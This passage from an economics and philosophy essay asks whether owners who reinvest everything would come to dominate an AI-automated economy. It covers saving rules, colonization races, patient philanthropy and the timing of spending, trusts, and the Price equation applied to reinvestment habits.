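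*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays from 2026, cites estimates of γ that range from about 1 to 2 and a survey of more than 200 economists, whose most common answer was 1 and whose average was 1.35. An owner with a γ of 1.35 and a discount rate of 3 per cent loses half her relative wealth in about 20 years at a return of 5 per cent, but in two and a half years at a return of 100 per cent. With a γ of 1, she would take 23 years at either return. So a difference in tastes that barely matters at today's returns could determine which owners keep up in a fast-growing economy.

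If γ is below 1, high returns can reduce an owner's spending to zero. Someone with a γ of 0.5 and a discount rate of 3 per cent spends 1 per cent of her wealth a year when the return is 5 per cent. At 6 per cent or more, she spends nothing, because she would always rather wait. While such returns lasted, her account would be indistinguishable from a growth maximizer's. Few estimates of γ are that low, though some altruists might have such a value.

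An owner who expects war, confiscation or extinction, by contrast, has a reason to discount the future more and spend sooner. In one illustration in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with a γ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, rational saving reduces an economy's growth from 59 to 32 per cent a year. An owner who followed that saving rule while a rival reinvested everything would fall to half the rival's wealth in about two and a half years.

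### From the Earth's energy use to the Sun's output

Growth at these rates must eventually run into physical limits. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is about 19 trillion times as much, or about 44 doublings. Suppose the reinvestor's wealth grows in proportion to the energy he uses, from today's level to the whole output of a star.

| | At a 5% return | At a 100% return |
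|---|---|---|
| Time for 44 doublings | 610 years | 30 years |
| Wealth spender, relative to the reinvestor | About a hundred-millionth | 40% |
| Income spender | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Fixed-sum spender | 40% | 97% |

The income spender's wealth relative to the reinvestor's depends only on the total amount of growth. She ends with about a five-hundredth of the reinvestor's wealth whether that growth takes six centuries or three decades, although she is by then about 40 billion times richer than when she started. The wealth spender's relative wealth depends on how long the growth takes, and she ends with a substantial fraction of the reinvestor's wealth if it is fast but almost nothing if it is slow.

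The same contrast appears if growth maximizers begin with 1 per cent of the world's wealth. By the time the whole economy reached the Sun's output, they would own about 92 per cent of it if everyone else were an income spender, but about 2.5 per cent if everyone else were a wealth spender and returns were 100 per cent.

*Is Piketty's Second Law of Capitalism Fundamental?* shows that net saving falls to zero as growth does, both in the textbook growth model and in the theory of optimal saving. Once growth stops, owners as a group spend all their income except what they need for repairs. A growth maximizer who wanted more capital could then only buy it from somebody else, and an owner who spent her income but refused to sell would keep her share.

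### How fast could an automated economy grow?

The return that matters here is the one available to someone who reinvests everything. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates it using US government tables of what each industry buys from every other, such as how much steel goes into cars. Combined with figures for the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, these tables can be used to calculate the highest rate at which the economy could reproduce itself if nobody consumed anything. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the method.

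The calculation assumes that machines can do all work but that technology otherwise stands still. With free labour and factories running as they would in a wartime emergency, the economy could grow at a continuous rate of 85 per cent a year. Paying for robots at $30,000 each, and for the computers that control them, reduces this to 79 per cent. Poorer ores and costlier energy reduce it to 70 per cent, and delays in installing equipment and finishing buildings reduce it to 59 per cent, or a doubling every 1.2 years. If every plant ran every hour of the week, the final figure would be 95 per cent instead of 59. A later part of the series assumes producers can also choose cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and the best production methods from any period since 1947. Its central estimate is between 100 and 200 per cent, or a doubling every four to eight months.

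Binder's article uses the same method and estimates a doubling time of roughly a year. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. He doesn't expect growth this fast immediately, because today's factories mostly make the wrong things. In his model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

Many economists expect nothing like this. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that the slowest tasks in production limit the pace of the whole. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people to machines. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives the example of a computer that inverts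 matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He thinks growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks.

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts vary with the scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports figures from their paper in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and explosive growth might become detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, reports that growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in their fastest scenario, but he expects at least 30 per cent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

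Binder's answer to the weak links is that if people must still do one task in 20, workers displaced by machines from the other 19 can do it, so production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. He expects machines to be able to do the remaining tasks by then. Even if they couldn't, an income spender would fall to about 55 per cent of a reinvestor's wealth during that 20-fold expansion. A boom that stalled early could therefore shift a good deal of wealth, though far less than 44 doublings would.

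Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised other doubts. One thought the main obstacle might be expanding production of advanced chips. The author replied that chips account for too little of the capital an automated economy needs. Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Someone answered that owners might want weapons, or a world remade to suit their religion, and that automated factories could multiply without any consumers. That answer is right about what is physically possible, but it assumes that some owners want growth far beyond what they could consume.

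For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. Economists forecast annual growth of only 3.5 per cent by 2050 even in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They also expected the richest tenth of American households to own 80 per cent of the wealth by 2050 in that scenario. Economists gave the scenario a 14 per cent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

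Growth of 3.5 per cent would imply returns of roughly 5 or 6 per cent for owners who follow Ramsey's rule with typical values of γ and a low discount rate. The economists' forecast therefore resembles the left-hand column of the tables above, and Binder's resembles the right-hand column. I think Binder's conditional claim is better supported, because his critics mostly dispute whether full automation will come soon, and the survey's scenario stops short of full automation.

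### Who earns more, and who saves more?

Richer owners have tended to earn higher returns, which is another reason to doubt that wealth shares would stay fixed. A gap of one percentage point in returns has the same effect as spending an extra 1 per cent of wealth each year, and halves the poorer owner's relative wealth every 69 years. *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality* (Best and Dogra, 2023) cites Norwegian data in which richer households earn more even within the same class of asset. But Swedish data suggest that the rich earn more mostly because they take more risk.

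This is partly because research is worth more to owners with large fortunes. In Best and Dogra's example, studying investments full-time adds five percentage points to an owner's return. That is worth $50 million a year to somebody with a billion dollars, but only $500 to somebody with $10,000, who would earn more from a job.

Cheap AI advice could narrow this gap, and in Best and Dogra's model a narrower gap makes long-run inequality worse. If full-time management adds only half a percentage point to returns, it takes a much larger fortune to justify giving up a wage. Smaller capitalists run down their holdings, capital becomes scarcer and its return rises, and the few who remain accumulate until they are rich enough to manage their money full time. The result depends on people having wages to give up and on returns that fall as capital accumulates. Full automation would remove both, so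 the model applies better to the transition than to what follows it.

Small owners may also start with the wrong assets. Trammell and Patel report that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and that 42 per cent of Americans held no shares in 2022. An ordinary house doesn't help make robots, so good advice would help its owner only if she could sell it and live somewhere else.

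The rich have historically saved a larger share of their income than the poor, according to work by Karen Dynan and colleagues (2004) and by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman (2016), which Trammell and Patel cite. Piketty attributes this to the poor having to spend more of their income on necessities. Trammell and Patel doubt that this is the main reason, because the pattern continues all the way up the income scale, even among people whose income far exceeds their basic needs.

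These saving rates are an imperfect guide because they come from an economy with wages. A worker with £10,000 in the bank who saves 5 per cent of a £30,000 salary adds 15 per cent to her wealth in a year, before any return. A billionaire who earns a 5 per cent return and saves half of it adds 2.5 per cent. The worker's wealth grows faster even though she saves a much smaller share of her income, but she would lose that advantage if she lost her salary.

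Owners would probably also save a larger share of their income than people do today. Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If an owner kept spending four-fifths of her income at a return of 100 per cent, her wealth would halve about every ten months relative to that of an owner who reinvested everything. But Binder attributes today's low investment to the shortage of workers to operate more machines, and Ramsey's rule also implies more saving when returns are that high. With a γ of 1.35 and a discount rate of 3 per cent, she would spend about 28 per cent of her income.

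In his interview with Trammell and Imas, Patel points to Mark Zuckerberg, who could take large dividends from Meta but instead lets the company build data centres. Trammell adds that a liking for human company wouldn't by itself reduce an owner's share of wealth. Someone who prefers a human therapist and someone content with an AI would save equally if both lost interest in further wealth at the same rate. An owner who never loses interest saves more and ends up with most of the wealth.

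Imas objects that people seldom want to accumulate wealth for its own sake. He says they want admiration, and that the great industrialists ended up building libraries. If most owners had enough, he argues, returns would fall and the rest would have less reason to keep investing. Patel replies that the industrialists gave their money away because they were going to die, and that his argument holds even if only a few owners keep accumulating. Imas concedes he has no answer if wealth is that concentrated.

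Trammell observes that such exceptions have always existed but have not taken over, because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Faster growth leaves less time for that to happen. At a return of 5 per cent, growth maximizers with 1 per cent of all wealth need about 460 years to overtake a world of income spenders, long enough for some fifteen generations of heirs to have a chance to spend the money. At 100 per cent they need 23 years, so the original owner may still be alive.

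## Can an owner grow now and spend later?

An owner who spends nothing for now grows as fast as a growth maximizer, whatever she plans to do with the money later. Deferral is the instruction to accumulate now and spend on human ends later. If owners could defer and then did spend, competition would delay human ends but not displace them.

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that this could work even in a race across the universe. He imagined two civilizations that start colonizing empty space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts, like those in Carlsmith's talk, want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then devote resources to welfare.

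Both sides would send out probes that land in a star system, build copies of themselves and launch the copies onwards. Each probe needs star charts, a vast library of technical knowledge and an AI to guide it. An extra order to produce welfare once the expansion is over might take up a billionth of the storage. The order could simply tell the probes to obey later messages from home, without describing a good life. Fuel, engines and shielding weigh far more than memory, so the order might slow the probes by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. These figures are illustrative, but luck with the spacing of the stars would matter far more than a handicap of that size.

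Shulman's argument depends on three conditions. The reachable universe must be finite, because in an endless race even a difference of a trillionth would eventually decide the outcome. He thinks it is, because cosmic expansion is carrying all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach. The probes must also copy the order faithfully through many generations, which computers can do by comparing spare copies and correcting errors. Finally, the Eudaimonians must be able to hold what they have settled after they stop racing. Shulman expects the distances between stars to help defenders, but an essay in Nautilus argues that colonizing space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. If so, the Eudaimonians might have to keep arming instead of turning to welfare.

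An owner of capital can even more easily instruct her AI to grow her wealth now and spend it later. But an economy has no obvious endpoint, comparable to settling the last galaxy, at which she would know that the competition is over.

### When should a colonist stop racing?

Shulman was responding to the idea that competing colonists would use up the resources of space just to travel faster. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, build up capital there and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever arrives first takes them. If only one seed in a thousand survives the journey, a colony must launch a thousand to replace itself. If it could launch two thousand, its descendants could leave each oasis a little sooner with fewer seeds and still replace themselves, so they would pull ahead. After a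 long enough race, the colonists at the front are those who travel at the highest average speed that still lets them replace themselves.

Colonists in this model also accumulate first and spend later. Each colony puts everything into growth until its growth rate falls to the rate at which it discounts delay, and then spends almost all its capital on seeds. But that spending buys more expansion. Colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' tastes, so they chase the front instead of building a lasting civilization. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

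A decade later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* described how settled life might follow the colonization front. Colonists who give up too easily after bad luck lose out, because later good luck might carry them forward again. But a colony far behind the front has little chance of catching up, so its lineage loses almost nothing by leaving a few settlers there, and selection works against this only weakly. Conquering even a moderately developed oasis would take more resources than it would gain, so the first settlers could hold it indefinitely. A region's long-term future would then depend on which early colonists chose to leave settlers. Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants a million years from now.

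This second result supports Shulman, provided some colonists at the front still want something besides speed. Commenting on Shulman's argument, Hanson agreed that patient colonists who began with a large part of the frontier could end with a large part of the unburned resources if they competed as aggressively as everyone else and used an oasis only once it had fallen too far behind to matter. But he added that this requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

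An obedient AI would put off spending for as long as its owner told it to, but she could change that order at any time. She would also have to decide what counts as the end of the race.

### Why the spending date may never come

Suppose an owner wants to pay for school places and cares little about who gets them or when. Let r be her annual return, p the annual rise in the cost of a place, and ρ her discount rate. If she waits a year, each pound becomes 1 + r pounds, each place costs 1 + p times as much, and she values the result less by a factor of 1 + ρ. Waiting is better whenever

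1 + r > (1 + p)(1 + ρ).

Suppose an owner has £1 million and earns a return of 5 per cent a year. A place costs £1,000 today, that cost rises by 2 per cent a year, and she discounts the future by 1 per cent a year. She can pay for 1,000 places now. If she waits a year, she can pay for 1,029, which are worth as much to her as 1,019 today. If she waits ten years, the places she can pay for are worth as much to her as 1,210 today, and if she waits a century, about 6,700.

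The inequality doesn't depend on the date, so as long as the three rates stay the same, waiting another year is always better than spending now. But if she waits every year, she never spends and pays for no places, which is the worst result.

*The philanthropist's paradox* describes the same trap with a trust whose executors must keep investing its money until spending it would do the most good. Fast growth makes the trap harder to escape. If the owner's money doubled every year, she would prefer to spend now only if she valued next year's school places at less than half of today's.

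A patient owner should expect the inequality to hold most of the time. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) interviewed Trammell on the 80,000 Hours podcast about patient philanthropy, which means investing charitable money for decades or centuries before giving it away. Trammell explains that impatient people keep interest rates high. If helping someone will cost 4 per cent more next year and people discount their own well-being by 2 per cent a year, they will lend only at about 6 per cent interest. A donor who doesn't share their impatience gains the difference of about 2 per cent every year.

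The interview also distinguishes growth in a fund's wealth from growth in its share of the world's wealth. At 7 per cent a year, a fund grows about 750,000-fold in two centuries. If that return is two percentage points above the growth of the world's wealth, the fund's share grows only about 52-fold. An owner who defers spending gains on people who spend now, but only keeps pace with a growth maximizer who earns the same return.

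The calculation so far assumes that the thousandth school place is worth as much to the owner as the first. If each extra place is worth less to her than the one before, she has a reason to start spending sooner. That reason may be too weak if her γ is below 1. Under Ramsey's rule, which *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* applies to giving, an owner with a γ of 0.5 and a return of 100 per cent would spend nothing unless she discounted the future by more than 50 per cent a year. So the altruists with a γ near zero, who were the human-centred owners best placed to survive in a fast-growing economy, are also the most likely never to spend.

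In an online discussion of the interview, Phil Trammell argued that an owner should eventually stop waiting, because her fund will grow large enough to affect how much good another pound can do. She should start spending once the gain from further investment only just makes up for the risk of losing everything, and from then on divide the money between spending and investment. If a perfectly patient donor and a donor with ordinary impatience support a narrow cause with equal funds, Trammell guesses that the patient one should start spending after about 50 years. For someone who wants to raise human consumption in general, he suggests something like a thousand years, and admits that "you'd probably never make it".

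Risk alone may not persuade an owner to spend sooner. *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes a calculation by Hanson that money earning 2 per cent a year would grow by a factor of about a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) in 12,000 years, even after allowing for a one in a thousand chance that anyone receives it. A commenter objected that with a 1 per cent chance of losing the fund each year, the chance of it lasting that long would be about 4 in 10⁵³. That is correct, but each year of waiting would still raise the fund's expected value by almost 1 per cent. An owner who cared only about expected value would keep waiting and almost certainly lose everything. Trammell adds that investors who share a danger demand a higher return to make up for it, so a more dangerous world doesn't always favour spending sooner.

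### Other reasons to put off spending

Rivals give an owner another reason to wait. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson points out that people who plan for the distant future often assume that nobody will oppose them, although competitors would look for ways to undermine their plans. Suppose two owners each hold half the world's wealth, and each would start spending if the other did. If neither trusts the other to stop growing, both will keep growing, though neither is a growth maximizer. An owner who wants something positional, such as political influence, has even more reason to wait, because a large fortune can't buy it if others have larger ones.

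An owner may also face the same decision in every generation. *The philanthropist's paradox* gives the example of a donor in 2017 who cares only about people alive when he makes his choice. His money doubles every 50 years, so in 2217 it could do 16 times as much good, but nobody he cares about would be alive to benefit. So he decides to spend it in 2067. By then a new generation exists, and he cares about its members too, so by the same reasoning he should wait until 2117. He could have foreseen this in 2017, and he would have done more good by giving the money away then.

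An owner's wishes may also change. The economist Eva Vivalt favours putting money into a fund now for later use, partly because people who intend to donate later may change their minds. Someone who has watched a fortune grow for 30 years may also find it hard to stop saving. In *Self-Control for the Righteous*, Kivetz and Simonson (2002) studied people who find it difficult to choose a luxury such as a cruise over savings or necessities. Such people may commit to the luxury in advance so that they can't save the money instead. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, models the more familiar consumer, who wants to limit her later choices because her preferences are inconsistent over time. An owner who defers spending may need to guard first against spending too early and then against not spending at all.

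Waiting to spend also does nothing for people who need help in the meantime. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell calculates that money invested today and given in about 279 years to typical investors in rich countries could do more good than the same money given now to the world's poorest people. He doesn't recommend this, and the result assumes that everyone's welfare counts equally and that money would still be of some use to people 250 times richer than today's investors. But an owner who followed such an argument for waiting could end up far from her original purpose, and if that purpose was to care for her own parent, she would achieve none of it.

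*When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) holds that a life saved today is worth the same as a life saved in a thousand years, and concludes that a charity should not default to either holding or spending its money. Atlantic Philanthropies' *Value, Time and Time-Limited Philanthropy* (2017) recommends giving soon if the social benefits of a grant would grow faster than the money would. For example, a child treated this year may stay healthy for decades. Giving early can therefore do more good for the world and still reduce the giver's share, because the benefits don't add to her wealth.

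Giving capital away differs from spending it, because somebody still owns the capital. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* describes a hypothetical gift of $10 billion to poor people now. If they invested it at 7 per cent a year, they or their heirs would have $8.68 trillion in 2126, as much as a patient donor could have accumulated for them. The gift would move wealth from one human-centred owner to many others without reducing the total these owners held. In practice the recipients would probably spend much of it, which suggests that they have needs the donor's plan would leave unmet for a century.

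Owners who differ in patience could fund a shared cause at different times. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds that in the simplest cases only impatient donors fund the cause early on, and only patient donors fund it later. Trammell (2020) finds that a patient donor often does best to invest everything until she is rich enough to subsidize the others' future spending. This arrangement funds human ends throughout, but it needs a supply of impatient donors, whose fortunes shrink relative to everyone else's.

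### What happened to funds that waited

Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia when he died in 1790, on condition that the money stay invested for 200 years. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, Boston received $5 million in 1990 and Philadelphia $2.3 million. Readers of *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* put the returns after inflation at only 2.2 and 1.8 per cent a year. One added that £1,000 in Franklin's time was as large a part of the American economy as about $380 million is today. Franklin's money grew greatly and was spent when he chose, but its share of the economy fell to at most a few per cent of what it had been.

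In the same discussion, the writer Gwern argues that most long-lived funds have done far worse. The Islamic world had many thousands of waqfs, charitable endowments meant to last forever, but few survived or grew. No endowment from ancient Greece or Rome is known to exist today. The Catholic Church owned about a quarter of England before the state took its property, and Japanese monasteries grew so powerful that the warlord Oda Nobunaga destroyed them. Nobody confiscated the estate of Wellington Burt, an American businessman, but his trustees lost about three-quarters of its real value in almost a century.

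*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* suggests subtracting the annual risk from such dangers from the growth rate, so a 1 per cent risk of loss each year turns a 5.2 per cent return into about 4.2 per cent. Gwern cites an estimate that 99 per cent of organizations fail within a century. A fund with the same risk would have a 4.5 per cent chance of failing each year, which would cancel nearly all of a 5 per cent return.

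Trammell replies that the failures weren't independent, since a single conquest can destroy every endowment in a region. Thousands of lost waqfs may therefore reflect a small number of disasters, and the annual risk to a new fund could be much lower than the number of failures would imply. Gwern answers that the funds still failed, whatever the reason. Another participant expects the risk to fall much further under a stable world government or an automated legal system. Gwern's examples are strong evidence against relying on a human institution for a thousand years, but weaker evidence about an AI trustee over 30 years.

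Selection among owners depends on whether these dangers hit deferring owners harder than growth maximizers. War and confiscation threaten both. Trustees who drift from the founder's purpose mainly threaten the deferring owner, because a growth maximizer wants trustees to go on accumulating for its own sake. Obedient AI could prevent this drift, and it wouldn't steal from the fund. Hanson thinks families, firms and nations have saved so little, despite returns well above the rate of growth, partly because they couldn't trust people to manage assets for the long term. They instead put their efforts into winning converts, raising children, gaining prestige and fighting wars, where agents find it harder to embezzle. With a trustworthy AI to manage the money, both deferring owners and growth maximizers could accumulate for longer.

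### Choosing when to stop

Franklin fixed a date for spending. Scott Alexander, in *Investment and Inefficient Charity*, reports a simpler version from Hanson, who advised people to invest their money and donate it just before they die. A trust or a firm has no such natural deadline. A fixed date doesn't put an owner at a competitive disadvantage until it arrives, but choosing the date is hard, especially when growth is fast. If fortunes double every year, an owner who stops growing hers ten years before her rivals has about a thousandth of the wealth she would have had by stopping when they did. At a return of 5 per cent, she has about three-fifths of it. Rivals who know the date can also plan for it.

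She could instead tell her AI to spend once she owns a certain share of the world's wealth. This would stop her from spending while her share was still small, but she might never reach the target. Suppose she has 1 per cent of all wealth, growth maximizers have 19 per cent, and owners who spend have the other 80. If everyone earns the same return, she gains on the spenders but not on the growth maximizers. Her share rises towards 5 per cent as the spenders' share shrinks to almost nothing, so if she had told her AI to wait until she owned 10 per cent, it would never start spending.

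An event can also trigger the spending. Klausner's *When Time Isn't Money* (2003) reports that Bill Gates promised his foundation would pay to distribute an AIDS vaccine around the world once one existed, even if this used up its $24 billion endowment. Meanwhile, the foundation was paying out about the 5 per cent a year that the law required. Such a trigger directs money to a need when it can be useful. But the event might happen in the middle of the race, when spending would set the owner back most against rivals, or it might never happen.

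The trigger closest to Shulman's plan is the end of expansion. An owner could order her AI to start spending once returns had stayed below, say, 2 per cent for 20 years. Until then she would match the growth maximizers, and afterwards she could spend her income without losing share, as long as she kept her capital and could defend it. She might mistake a lull for the end and lose share when growth resumed. Requiring more proof would reduce that risk but delay her spending. At a return of 100 per cent, the economy would reach the Sun's output in about 30 years, so she might live to enjoy the result, but at 5 per cent it would take six centuries.

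An owner who spends a small fraction every year doesn't have to choose when to start spending, but her loss of share compounds. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* quotes Ben Todd's remark that even the keenest advocates of patience would spend something now, perhaps half a per cent of their money a year instead of 4 per cent. An owner who spent half a per cent a year would have 86 per cent as much wealth as a growth maximizer after 30 years, but only 5 per cent as much after 610 years. If she spent 4 per cent a year, she would have 30 per cent as much after 30 years.

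None of these plans works if the owner cancels it, so she may want to bind herself with a trust. She would need good advice about when the trust should spend. Atlantic Philanthropies' *Deliberate Deployment or Perpetuity* observes that professional advisers seldom ask new philanthropists about timing, because the answer may conflict with the advisers' interests. The law may also restrict her trust. *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations* discusses a limit on trusts that only accumulate, which is separate from any limit on how long a trust may last.

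Intent alignment also doesn't settle whether an AI running a binding trust should obey what its owner wants today or what she ordered 30 years ago. If it follows her current wishes, she and later her heirs can postpone the spending again, but if it follows the old order, she may regret having given it. Gwern notes that some waqfs kept so strictly to their founders' terms that their work became useless or harmful. A trust that must stop growing on a certain day must stop even if a rival has become dangerous. If the owner allows an exception for dangerous rivals, whoever judges when it applies can use it to keep postponing the spending.

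An owner can ease the conflict between present and later needs by dividing her money, as the fixed-sum spender does. An endowment can support the people who depend on her now, while her AI follows her order to grow the rest until expansion ends. If growth is fast, the endowment takes little of her fortune and the wait is short. Slow growth means that the endowment takes much more, and that people she will never meet control the rest for centuries.

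## What is passed on, and what is being selected?

An order to grow a fortune for centuries must outlast the person who gives it. Heirs may spend the money, trustees may interpret the order differently, and other owners may copy it. Competition can permanently change the economy only if some part of an owner's strategy survives as it passes to heirs, trustees and imitators. Biologists have stated the conditions for this kind of change in terms general enough to cover wealth.

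The geneticist Richard Lewontin listed three of them in *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970):

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. These differences affect how fast they survive and reproduce.
3. Offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.

A population that meets all three conditions will evolve, whether the resemblance comes from genes or culture. Its members don't have to compete for anything scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, it will still take over. Growth maximizers can likewise become a larger part of the economy without taking money from anyone.

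Owners meet the first two conditions, because they reinvest different fractions of their income and this affects how fast they grow. The third, inheritance, is harder to apply, partly because a fortune can double many times while its owner has no children. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) considers a population that doesn't reproduce, but in which the sickly die sooner. He regards this as a fragment of natural selection, and thinks it pointless to ask how small a fragment still counts as natural selection. On this view, one lifetime of unequal growth can change who owns what, but the change needs some kind of inheritance to continue.

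Godfrey-Smith also notes that success needn't be heritable as long as the trait that causes it is. If tall people have more children and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer helps anyone have more children. For owners, the trait is the habit of reinvesting that built their fortune. An heir who spends it all has not inherited that habit.

### Is the owner the thing that evolves?

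Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators from interactors. A replicator, such as a gene, makes copies of itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines an interactor as something that deals with its environment as a cohesive whole and whose success determines which replicators spread. An animal, for example, is an interactor for its genes.

In 1982 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter applied this thinking to firms and described a firm's routines as its genes. Winter had begun by testing Friedman's claim that competition makes firms behave as if they maximized profit. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (Winter, 2016), he recalls that in his early models the claim depended on assumptions about several issues Friedman had not mentioned. For the claim to hold, a firm must at least keep doing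 whatever made it profitable, and routines could provide that continuity.

Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, define a routine as an organized group's disposition to respond to certain cues with a certain sequence of actions. The disposition persists over a weekend when nobody is at work, and it can outlast any one employee if the replacement learns the job. They treat the routine as the replicator and the firm as the interactor.

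If an owner has an obedient AI, the closest thing to a routine is the owner's instruction to it, such as "reinvest everything" or "spend a fifth on schools". The interactor is the fortune together with whoever controls it. But competition could also select among people, family fortunes or institutions, and each of these outcompetes its rivals in a different way.

| Candidate | How it gains ground | What can change its strategy |
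|---|---|---|
| Person | Her wealth grows | A change of mind |
| Family fortune | It grows and passes to heirs | Heirs with other tastes |
| Firm | It reinvests profits and attracts investors | New managers or shareholders |
| Trust | Its assets grow | Trustees, courts or an expiry date |
| State | Its economy or territory grows | Elections, coups or conquest |
| Instruction | Its owners grow richer, or more owners adopt it | Rewording or misreading |

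The choice of candidate affects who appears to be winning. A family with ten children gains on a family with one if we count people, but not if we count wealth, because the ten children only divide the same fortune. This is why Trammell and Patel reject the prediction that people with high birthrates will inherit the earth, at least while nobody limits inequality.

An instruction also doesn't have to be passed on perfectly. Godfrey-Smith points out that natural selection needs only that parents and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. A thrifty family can therefore take part in selection even if each generation is thrifty in its own way.

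### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that divides any change in the average of a trait in a population into selection and everything else. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) explains it using shares of a population, which makes it easy to apply to shares of wealth. In one of Price's examples, a chemist mixes several flasks of solution and pours more from the stronger ones. The mixture is stronger than the average flask because of selection, even though nothing has reproduced.

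For owners, the trait is the fraction of income they reinvest, and the average gives each owner weight in proportion to her wealth. The equation is

change in the average = selection + transmission,

where

selection = Σ (p′ᵢ − pᵢ) zᵢ

transmission = Σ p′ᵢ (z′ᵢ − zᵢ).

Here zᵢ is the fraction that owner i reinvests, pᵢ is her share of all wealth at the start, and Σ means the sum over all owners. At the end, p′ᵢ is the share that belongs to her or to whoever received her fortune, and z′ᵢ is the fraction that these holders reinvest.

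The selection term holds everyone's habits fixed and counts only the movement of wealth between owners. It is positive when those who reinvest more gain share. It equals the covariance between an owner's reinvestment rate and her relative growth, p′ᵢ/pᵢ, that is, how far the two rise and fall together. The transmission term counts changes of habit within each fortune, such as when an owner changes her mind or leaves her money to someone with other tastes.

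Suppose Anna and Ben each start with £1 million and earn a return of 100 per cent, paid at the end of the year. Anna reinvests all her income and Ben reinvests 80 per cent of his, so the average reinvestment rate is 90 per cent. Anna ends the year with £2 million and Ben with £1.8 million. Anna now has 52.6 per cent of their combined wealth, and selection has raised the average, weighted by wealth, to about 90.5 per cent. If Anna then dies and her heirs reinvest 95 per cent, the transmission term is 52.6 per cent of a five-point fall, or about −2.6 points. This lowers the average to 87.9 per cent, a fall about five times as large as the year's gain from selection.

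Heirs don't take over every year, though. If Anna lives for another 25 years instead of one, selection raises the average by 8.7 points before her heirs lower it by 4.7. At a return of 5 per cent, selection raises the average by only 1.2 points in 25 years, and her heirs lower it by 2.8. Fast growth strengthens selection because wealth grows more between handovers.

Selection may not change a population even when children strongly resemble their parents. Godfrey-Smith describes an example by the philosopher Robert Brandon in which richer people have more children and wealth is highly heritable (the slope of children's wealth on parents' wealth is 0.74). But many children end up a little poorer than their parents, which exactly cancels the effect of selection, so the next generation has the same mix of rich and poor. Average resemblance can also overstate how far selection can go, as when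 most families pass on their thrift but the fastest-growing fortunes go to careless heirs.

The equation can't forecast any of this. Nettle (2020) explains in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that it restates a past change in a way that separates the causes, and that the next generation may behave differently.

### How a strategy spreads

Heirs inherit money more reliably than they inherit a strategy. Once people can no longer build new fortunes from wages, Trammell and Patel expect a child's wealth to depend on how much her parents have per child and what fraction of it they pass on. They also cite a finding that about half of what people leave behind is money they didn't live long enough to spend. Such bequests reveal little about what the dead person wanted the heirs to do, and nothing obliges the heirs to keep saving.

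A trust can prevent heirs from spending their inheritance quickly. Trammell and Patel note that complex family trusts already do this, and they expect more investment in such "commitment technology". In the Price equation, a trust that works keeps z′ equal to z, so the transmission term is zero for that fortune.

Imitation can spread a strategy much faster than growth can. Suppose there are ten equally rich owners, one of whom reinvests everything while the others reinvest 80 per cent. The average reinvestment rate is 82 per cent. If three of the others copy the first, the average jumps to 88 per cent. Without imitation, unequal growth would take about 17 years to produce the same change at a return of 100 per cent, and about 187 years at 5 per cent.

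Whether this is selection depends on whether we count fortunes or instructions. No fortune has gained on any other, so if we count fortunes, the whole change falls under the transmission term. If we count instructions, the instruction to reinvest everything has gone from one copy to four, which is pure selection. The distinction matters in practice because a policy that stopped large fortunes from outgrowing small ones would not stop small owners from adopting the large owners' instructions.

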